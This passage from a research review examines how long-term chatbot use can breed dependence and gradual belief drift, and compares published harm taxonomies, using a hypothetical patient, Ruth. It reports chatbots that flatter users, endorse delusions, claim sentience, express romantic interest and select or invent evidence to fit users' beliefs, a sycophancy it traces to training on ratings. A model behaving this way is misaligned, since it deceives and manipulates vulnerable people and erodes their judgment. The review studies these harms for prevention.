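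It is also hard to establish whether low well-being or heavy chatbot use comes first. Surveys of companion users often find that the heaviest users feel worst. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who turned to AI companions for emotional support. But people with few friends have more reason to download a companion app, and *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the research, notes that the research can't establish which came first.

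Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year to examine whether using chatbots for company makes people lonelier or lonely people turn to chatbots. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. People who increased their use also felt more emotionally isolated at the next survey, four months later, but that result relied on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, and something else, such as a breakup, could have caused both the increased use and the isolation.

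Other recent work suggests that companion apps can both help and harm users. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports that emotionally intelligent companions can improve users' mental health but may harm their relationships with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined interviews with comparisons of users' social media posts over time, and suggests that companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen their distress.

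It seems likely that loneliness leads some people to chatbots, and that the chatbot then makes it easier for some of them to stay lonely. If so, a company can't dismiss dependence on the grounds that its users were already lonely, but it also shouldn't assume that taking the chatbot away would help them.

### What happens to people's own judgment

There is much less evidence about people relying on a chatbot's judgment in place of their own, especially on personal matters. Most studies of reliance use tasks with a correct answer, which lets researchers check whether people were right to trust the AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that few studies cover questions without a correct answer, such as whether to forgive a friend. Studies of AI-assisted decisions also tend to last a single session. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026),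 the longer ones mostly examine whether people trust the AI appropriately, rather than whether they can still reason well without it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the most relevant trial. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed relationships, habits and other personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People generally preferred to get advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The effect is small, but it appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

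The result also shows how the two forms of dependence can reinforce each other. Much of the sycophantic AI's appeal seemed to come from people's feeling that it understood them, and it didn't draw them in by making them more certain. Someone may go to a chatbot for comfort and end up taking its advice because it is comforting.

However, people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people followed AI advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, but also an experiment in which participants rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Regular use doesn't necessarily weaken judgment either. In a study of chess players who received AI feedback, whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it.

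Dagnino and colleagues found several studies in which heavy reliance on AI was associated with weaker skills and with worse performance once the AI was unavailable. But more than half of the studies in their review sampled students, and losing the ability to write an essay is different from becoming unable to make personal decisions, such as whether to end a relationship. No trial has yet followed people long enough to show whether a chatbot can cause people to lose the ability to make such decisions.

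### Is it an addiction?

Some researchers think severe dependence is a behavioural addiction, like gambling disorder. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish addiction to escapist roleplay, to a pseudosocial companion, and to "epistemic rabbit holes". In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) also argue for an addiction framework.

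Many users describe themselves as dependent on chatbots. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums and found that trouble with self-control was the most common theme. That theme included 153 posts about relapse, recovery and support. But one of the forums is called r/ChatbotAddiction, so people who post there have often already decided they are addicted.

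By contrast, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 original studies of robots and chatbots for the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports and concluded that these studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct addiction. Dolan (2026) reported on the review on 2 December in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

The terms "attachment" and "problematic use" have stricter definitions here than in everyday usage. In psychology, an attachment bond has four functions: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and is upset by separation. Liking a chatbot and using it often would not be enough to count as an attachment bond. Problematic use means that someone loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite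 conflict and harm.

The researchers had lost the records of the review's original search and had to check and rebuild the set of studies, which they describe as non-exhaustive. The twelve inconclusive studies also can't rule out addiction in some people. A randomized trial gives another reason to doubt that chatbots are addictive. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

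On present evidence, a company shouldn't tell users they are addicted. It can still monitor for dependence, because someone who has stopped calling her sister is losing something important whether or not she meets the criteria for addiction.

### Telling dependence from heavy use

Hours of use are as weak a sign of dependence as they are of looping. A novelist might spend four hours a day working on a manuscript with a chatbot without relying on it for comfort or decisions, while someone who uses one for twenty minutes a day might consult it about every decision. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly notes that, when people use chatbots for companionship, similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages distress.

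The table contrasts heavy but healthy use with dependence. It draws on the criteria for problematic use and on the studies above, but nobody has validated it as a test.

| Area of life | Heavy but healthy use | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | Sees friends as before, or rehearses hard conversations and then has them | Cancels plans to talk to the chatbot, or stops confiding in anyone else |
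| Decisions | Asks for options, disagrees with some and chooses | Asks for a verdict even on small matters and nearly always accepts it |
| Control | Stops when tired or finished | Tries to cut down and repeatedly fails |
| Time without the chatbot | Finds an outage annoying | Becomes distressed, or puts off decisions until it returns |
| Costs | Cuts back when sleep or work suffers | Carries on despite the damage |

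A monitor can detect some of these signs better than others. Delegated judgment is fairly easy to see because both the request for a verdict and the user's response appear in the conversation. Distress about time without the chatbot may appear there too, and the EmoClassifiers include a check for it. This distress also surfaces when a company changes a model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve after an update to a companion's personality. But a monitor usually can't detect cancelled dinners or unanswered calls unless the user mentions them.

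As with looping, a change can be more useful than the level at one time. If someone mentioned three friends in January and none by June, that could be a sign of displacement, whereas a person who had no friends in January may have found some company in the chatbot. Even then, the first user might only have stopped discussing her friends. The company would have to ask users about signs that don't appear in conversations. It could use a short survey to ask whether they see their friends less or have tried to cut down on their chatbot use, though the people who most want to hide their use are probably the least likely to answer.

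## Gradual belief drift in long conversations

By night 90, Ruth believed that her doctors were hiding something, although the medical evidence suggested they weren't. Most of what she had heard in favour of the idea came from her conversations with a chatbot.

Drift like Ruth's requires a user who looks for confirmation and a model that tends to give it. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that people commonly test a hunch by looking for examples that fit it. Ruth's last question, "What do doctors leave out when they tell a patient her heart is fine?", implies that they leave something out. A chatbot that answers it as asked will list a few omissions, and Ruth can base the next night's questions on that list.

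*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop bidirectional belief amplification. The user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, the replies strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next replies. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion, a fixed belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence. The same loop can also shift much more ordinary beliefs.

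### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy comes partly from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like those rated highly. Raters tend to like replies that support what they already think, so the model can learn to agree whether or not agreement helps the user. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to judging a scholar's contribution by counting citations. Ratings are only a proxy for the user's interests, and training can improve the ratings without serving those interests.

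*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that replies to people who wanted their self-image confirmed were the most sycophantic, scoring nearly twice as high as replies to unethical proposals. Simple guardrails cut sycophancy scores by 60.9%.

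Changing how people rate replies may not be enough, though. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, by the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026), models a company that wants its answers to look reliable. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe, even though nobody rewards agreement itself. Ruth would probably look up a claim that surprised her and accept a familiar one without checking.

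### From 5% to 75% in ten replies

Suppose that on night 80 Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that her doctors are hiding something. She mentions it every night, and the chatbot always agrees that she may be right. She treats each agreement as modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning she thinks the chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. That ratio would be about right for a friend who agreed with her 90% of the time when she was right and 60% of the time when she was wrong.

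Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* agreements they are 1.5ⁿ ÷ 19.

| Agreements so far | Odds that the idea is true | Ruth's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 20 | 175 | 99% |

Ruth's confidence in the idea never rises by more than about ten percentage points in a night. But the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not the idea was true, so its agreement was no evidence either way. The correct likelihood ratio was 1, and her confidence should have stayed at 5%.

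The example assumes that Ruth counts every agreement as fresh evidence, gives each one the same weight and hears nothing relevant from anyone else. Real people are less mechanical, and most know that one friend repeating himself ten times is weaker evidence than ten friends agreeing. But a chatbot can make the repetition harder to notice by rewording its agreement each night and adding a new argument. The assumption about outside evidence fits Ruth fairly well, since she has stopped asking her friends.

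Suspicion changes the result. Suppose Ruth initially sees a 50% chance that the chatbot agrees with everything, and otherwise expects it to behave like the friend. Her belief then peaks at about 7% after five agreements and starts to fall, because an unbroken run of agreement suggests that she is talking to a flatterer. If real chatbots were this easy to see through, a warning label might be all users needed.

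### Why knowing about sycophancy is not enough

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a harder case, in which the chatbot flatters the user only some of the time. In each round, the user voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence and reports on one. In its impartial replies, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In its sycophantic replies, it says whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

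Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. The users started out 50% sure of the false answer, and the study counted how many became at least 99% sure of it within 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot and an unsuspecting user, this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and half the time when all of them were. The simulated chatbot only supported whatever the user had just said, and had no goal of persuading anyone of either answer.

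The researchers then tried two remedies. When they restricted the chatbot to true statements, fewer users spiralled, but sycophancy still caused harm because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention. When users knew fully how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and could work out how sycophantic theirs was, the rate fell much further. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, these users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk declined because constant flattery is easy to spot.

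Combining the remedies didn't remove the risk either. Informed users were worse off with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect. A company therefore can't rely on accurate answers and a warning alone to protect users. Chandra and colleagues also point out that Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

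Batista and Griffiths prove a related result about averages. They consider a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world, and a user who doesn't realise this. Imagine 100 such users who each give a conspiracy a 5% chance. Over a long conversation, about five would become nearly certain of the conspiracy and about 95 nearly certain that it was false. The average belief would still be 5%, so a company that tracked only the average would miss that every user had become far more certain without learning anything.

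*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents another mathematical model of these spirals, in which sufficiently strong and authentic outside evidence reverses the false belief. Together, the models show that a spiral can occur without mental illness or bad reasoning, but not how often real people behave like the simulated ones.

### Experiments on ordinary users

Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle to test their account on 557 people. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied new sequences, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

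| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples often discovered that their first guess was wrong, which explains the drop in their confidence. More of them also left before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), so the confidence figures are less reliable than they look. The task was also a number puzzle, which few people have strong feelings about, so the results may not apply to beliefs people care about.

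Other experiments used questions that people care about. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict and less willing to resolve it.

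However, these results provide little evidence about ordinary chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. They also note that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

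Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included that comparison, and its results are the best evidence against widespread drift. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made each decision without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

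The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who decided alone. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

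Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users discount a normal amount of flattery and learn from the rest of the reply. Sycophancy would then mislead people mainly when it exceeds what they are used to, or when they don't expect it. In line with this, the ordinary chatbot did less to bring together the beliefs of people who rarely used AI.

This can be reconciled with the simulations. Chandra and colleagues' informed users also moved towards the truth on average when the chatbot wasn't too sycophantic, and the harm fell on a minority who spiralled. Such a minority could easily go unnoticed in an average over 1,500 people. The experiments also measured the effects of short conversations, so they can't show what happens when a chatbot agrees with someone every night for three months. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice on a decision probably don't drift much, and the risk is probably concentrated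 among people who keep returning to the same belief.

### What the logs of severe cases contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong. Some responded to a survey the researchers advertised publicly and through word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who report emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions.

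Several of these conversations began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers developed 28 codes, or labels for what a message might contain. The codes cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. On a set of 560 items, its labels matched human judgments 78% of the time.

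The table gives the main frequencies as shares of the chatbot's or the user's own messages, averaged across participants so that the longest logs don't dominate. The last column shows how many of the AI's positive labels the human raters confirmed.

| Content of the message | Average share of messages | Labels confirmed by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
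| Chatbot brings in themes such as awakening or consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot overstates its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses friendship or partnership with the chatbot | 21.6% | 5 of 12 |
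| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The checks were small but matter to anyone reusing the codes. Human raters rejected most of the "grand significance" labels they checked, so the true share could be far below 37.5%. They rejected a much smaller share of the labels for claims of sentience.

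Explicit danger was rare by comparison. After checking by hand, the researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. Most of the problems were in messages that a crisis classifier isn't designed to detect.

After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such talk may keep people engaged, but their analysis can't establish this. Because it compares messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through, a longer remainder means a longer conversation overall. The result therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, and people who are already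 attached to a chatbot would probably both write such messages and stay longer.

Users and chatbots tended to follow each other closely. Once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that accounts of sycophancy focus too narrowly on particular beliefs and miss a deeper change in the person's experience, which it calls "existential drift". These romantic exchanges fit that argument, since planning a wedding with a chatbot involves more than a change of opinion.

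These figures can't be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are. The researchers selected people who had suffered harm and whose logs showed delusions, so every participant had the problem by design. The large number of messages doesn't help, because they come from only 19 people, one of whom contributed 31% of them. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbots flattered these users more than other users. Most of the messages with a known model involved GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Estimating how often reality distortion occurs requires a sample of ordinary conversations.

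### Would they have drifted anyway?

A sceptic could accept these logs as accurate and still argue that the chatbot made no difference. People have long built delusions around new technologies, including radio and television. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. They also note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which gives them more reason to talk to a chatbot. Even a harmless chatbot would therefore attract some people whose beliefs were about to become delusional.

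Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this objection on the logs of the same 19 people. They built two statistical models to predict which messages would endorse a delusion. In one, the user and the chatbot influenced each other, while in the other the chatbot could echo the user but not influence them. The two-way model fitted the logs much better, because the chatbot's earlier messages helped predict the user's later ones even after accounting for what the user had already written.

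Users' effect on the chatbot was strong at first but faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users started weaker but lasted longer, and it overtook the users' effect after about two messages. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its own earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again, while each of the other influences raised the odds by a quarter to a half. Making a chatbot less agreeable might therefore not be enough if it still tends to stay consistent with what it wrote earlier in the conversation.

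One message can predict a later one without causing it. A week without sleep or a worsening illness, for example, could affect both what a user wrote and what the chatbot wrote back. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would settle the question of cause, but it would be unethical. The labels were also imperfect, as human raters agreed with the AI on only about two thirds of the user messages it labelled as delusional.

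The randomised experiments on ordinary beliefs partly fill this gap, because prior vulnerability can't explain their results. They show that sycophancy can change people's attitudes and how certain they are, but not that it can cause a delusion. Together, the evidence makes it more likely than not that chatbots worsen some people's delusions and that vulnerability affects who is harmed. Nobody yet knows how many of the 19 would have been well without a chatbot.

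### A test with simulated users, and a possible remedy

Simulations let researchers study vulnerable users without putting anyone at risk. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 short conversations in which one copy of a model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, and found that each made the other more paranoid. But they had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than that it would happen without such instructions.

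Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) took a larger and more realistic approach in *AI Psychosis*. They identified 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. They matched this group with 18,596 users who didn't post about mental health but were similar in other ways, such as writing style. They then had a language model imitate individual users, based on five of each person's posts, in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models.

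To measure change, the researchers trained a classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how closely a message resembled posts from the first set of forums. This rating, called DelusionScore, rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots for simulated users based on those forums, and fell slightly for the comparison group. It rose fastest in conversations that questioned whether reality was real, where the chatbots often engaged with the idea, for instance by mentioning that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories. It also rose steeply in conversations about compulsive thoughts. The researchers link this to reassurance-seeking, which suggests that looping and belief drift can reinforce each other.

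They then tested a simple intervention in which the system scored the user's latest message before each reply and gave the score to the chatbot. The chatbots became more cautious, offering neutral clarification instead of building on the user's premise, and the scores now fell by nearly 0.02 per turn. The method needs no retraining, so a company could add it to an existing product.

The fall in scores is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers measured success with the same score they fed to the chatbot. Two people did independently label 100 conversations, and their labels matched the expected direction 88% of the time. But the simulated users were also language models, and real people with strong beliefs may not follow a chatbot's change of tone. Some may argue or open a new chat.

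The score measures language, not belief. Some of the forums are for people with depersonalisation, who feel detached from themselves but usually know that the feeling isn't literally true, and one is for people who daydream excessively. A rising score could mean that a simulated user was settling into the style of these forums. The study also had no condition in which the simulated users wrote without a chatbot, so their language might have drifted anyway. The researchers tried the intervention only on the vulnerable group, so they don't report how the extra caution would affect someone who just wanted to discuss philosophy.

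## How laboratories and academics classify these harms

A company that wants to count looping, dependence and belief drift needs written categories, so that two people who read the same conversation give it the same label. Several laboratories and academic groups have published such categories, but some groups label the chatbot's replies, some the user's behaviour or relationship with the chatbot, and some the damage to a person's life. What they choose to label largely determines whether a case like Ruth's is counted.

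### Labels for what the chatbot writes

OpenAI classifies these harms by content. In October 2025 it added two categories to the disallowed content it tests its models for, alongside hate, extremism and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), "emotional reliance" covers disallowed replies related to unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. "Mental health" covers disallowed replies when a user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, so ordinary health anxiety would fall outside it.

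These definitions classify each reply as either breaking the policy or not, with no levels of severity, and they don't take time into account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for models released that August, describes tests that use long simulated conversations, but they still measure the share of replies that comply. A conversation with ninety acceptable replies would get a perfect score regardless of what the user had come to believe by the end.

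OpenAI sets stricter thresholds for emotional reliance, sexual content, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and services when it believes a user may be under 18. The company trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take a break after extended use, the only one of these measures that depends on how long someone has used the chatbot. A monitor that adopted these rules would need to estimate each user's age, because the same reply could be acceptable for an adult but not for a teenager.

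Researchers at Microsoft have proposed a more detailed list. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, label eight behaviours that a rater can recognise in a single reply:

- **How the chatbot presents itself:** it claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body, or human experiences such as a childhood.
- **How it relates to the user:** it suggests that it needs the user to stay or return, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises to agree whatever the evidence, or helps the user violate someone else's privacy.

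Akpinar and colleagues call these behaviours risk factors and don't treat any single one as evidence of harm. Their proposal, which is research and not company policy, is to add the behaviours up over time to see whether they cluster or persist.

Narrow definitions make labelling easier. The researchers' automated labels matched a human annotator's on 92.4% of 2,959 judgments. But they used only one annotator, so the figure doesn't show whether two people would agree. The automated detectors did worst on claims of emotion, perhaps because it is hard to decide whether "I'm happy to help" counts as one.

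### Anthropic's three distortions and four amplifying factors

*Who's in Charge?* rates a whole conversation, including both sides. Its three main categories are the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, their value judgments, and their actions. The study also rates four "amplifying factors", which may make these distortions more likely but don't count as harm in themselves. Each category has four levels, from none to severe.

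| What the rater assesses | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI lets a minor error pass | It validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user occasionally asks what is right | The AI becomes a regular judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
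| Action distortion potential | The user asks for direction on small decisions | The user regularly delegates significant ones | The user delegates decisions across many areas of life |
| Authority projection | The user defers to the AI on one subject | The user regularly ranks its judgment above their own | The user submits to it as a master or divine authority |
| Attachment | Chatting is a pleasant routine | The user prefers the AI to people for emotional needs | The user's identity depends on the AI |
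| Reliance and dependency | The user checks with the AI out of habit | The user struggles without it | The user can't function without it |
| Vulnerability | The user is stressed but coping | The user is in acute distress or a major upheaval | The user is in crisis, extremely isolated or in danger |

The word "potential" matters because a conversation rarely shows what the user values or does afterwards. The study compares this potential to a patient's reliance on a doctor for both information and treatment. That reliance creates an opportunity for harm, but whether harm follows depends on how the doctor acts.

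Raters consider how often a pattern occurs and how much is at stake, then adjust their rating for how confident the AI sounds and whether the user pushes back. As a guide, one instance every five to ten messages counts as high density. Each rating covers a single conversation, so raters can recognise a pattern that spans several conversations only if the user mentions it, for example by writing "I keep coming back".

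Anthropic used a model to apply the scheme, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every correct rating except "severe". Most of the study's results combine moderate and severe cases, so they depend more on how well the model separates mild from moderate. The model could often confuse those two levels without affecting the 95% figure.

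### Separating reliance from harm

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a user's behaviour from its consequences. They list 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 "relational harms" to the user, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. The behaviours include treating the AI as a real companion, trusting its personal advice, describing it as uniquely understanding, and feeling less need for other people.

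Five annotators applied the scheme to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only roleplay. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations and at least one harm in 10.5%. The 63.2% isn't a rate of overreliance, because over a third of the recorded behaviours were people telling the AI about their private lives, which is normal on a companion app.

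The annotators counted a harm only if something linked it to the AI. A user's grief for a parent, mentioned to the chatbot, would not count, but distress because the chatbot seemed to reject the user would. This rule avoids blaming the chatbot for every sad conversation, but it also makes some harms hard to find. Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared, including depression and isolation.

These users may still have been depressed or isolated. Many of the logs were too short to show a gradual change. Among the 63 donors whose logs had usable timestamps, half had histories covering about a tenth of a day or less.

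The behaviours and harms are also not fully separate. "Emotional dependence to AI" is one of the behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms, and both involve relying on the AI for emotional support. The harm is meant to be the excessive version, but where the definitions overlap, the two will tend to occur together whether or not one causes the other.

### Schemes that start from the product or the passage of time

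In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) classify traits of the companion itself. They discuss 18 that may be harmful, four of them in detail. For example, a relationship with an AI has no natural end, and a companion may act as if it fears being abandoned. They link traits to eight possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and to 11 harms, including reduced autonomy, poorer human relationships and death. These links are hypotheses for others to test.

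One of the eight causes fits looping well, although Knox and colleagues don't make that connection. They describe products that give people what they want now rather than what they want on reflection, like someone who hands a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. A chatbot that reassures Ruth for the ninetieth time does something similar if she wishes she could stop asking.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) make time central to their classification of harms in *Affective AI Safety*. They distinguish harms from a single exchange, harms that build up over several exchanges, and long-term harms that reshape a person's feelings and judgement, possibly without them noticing. They argue that content moderation can't deal with the slower harms.

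Ifländer and colleagues also divide harms into three types. The first is "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional responses come to reflect the system's influence more than their own history. The second is relational harm, which includes attachment to the AI and the weakening of human relationships, and can also hurt the user's friends and family. The third is unfairness, such as when a system persistently misreads the emotions of one social group.

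The scheme is useful for thinking about what a monitor might miss, but it isn't ready for annotators to use. It doesn't define how long "long-term" is, and its summary table puts the second and third timescales in the same column.

Two other taxonomies have features worth borrowing. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024) separates AI behaviours from psychological impacts and the user's circumstances, because the same behaviour can affect people differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) labels a user's vulnerable message together with the chatbot's response, exchange by exchange and over longer periods. Labelling them together could help detect looping, where the question and the answer may each look harmless on its own.

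### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What it classifies | Unit of analysis | Is time in the definitions? | Looping | Dependence | Belief drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output | One reply | No | No | Yes, if a reply breaks policy | Only with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Output | One reply, for adding up later | No | No | Partly | Partly, through promises to agree |
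| *Who's in Charge?* | Risk of distortion, plus user state | One conversation | Within the conversation | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | User behaviour, relationship and outcome | One user message, in context | In a few categories | Partly | Yes | No category of its own |
| Knox and colleagues | Product traits and outcomes | The companion product | In some traits | Not among the 11 harms | Yes | Partly, through deception |
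| Ifländer and colleagues | Outcome | From one person to a whole society | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

No scheme here has a category for compulsive looping. The closest is "compulsive return behavior" in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, which applies when a user reports difficulty controlling their use of the AI and keeps returning despite trying to stop or knowing it harms them. Annotators confirmed one example among 12,726 user messages, and they agreed less on this category than on any other the researchers could assess. None of the automated detectors caught it, but one case is too few to judge them by.

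Even a reliable detector for this category would miss many loops, because the category depends on users saying that they can't stop and concerns their use of the chatbot in general. Ruth might use the chatbot for only five minutes a day, never try to stop, and think of herself as a careful patient.

### Ruth under three schemes

Suppose Ruth opens a new chat every night. The chatbot reassures her accurately until night 80, then starts agreeing that her doctors may be hiding something. The table applies the published definitions to three of her nights, though another coder might disagree with some of the labels.

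| Night | OpenAI's categories | Anthropic's three distortions | Nguyen and colleagues' behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "Could it be heart disease?" | No violation | None | Trusts the AI's personal advice |
| 51: "Is it more likely to be muscle or heart?" | No violation | None | Trusts the AI's personal advice |
| 90: "What do doctors leave out...?" | Probably no violation | Mild or moderate reality distortion potential | Trusts the AI's personal advice |

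Ruth's case probably fits none of OpenAI's categories. The replies don't encourage her to become attached to ChatGPT, and a suspicion about her doctors isn't clearly a sign of delusion.

Anthropic's scheme detects the drift on night 90. Validating a questionable belief even once can be rated moderate when the subject is medical, though cautious wording from the chatbot would lower the rating. The earlier nights get no distortion rating because the chatbot's answers were accurate.

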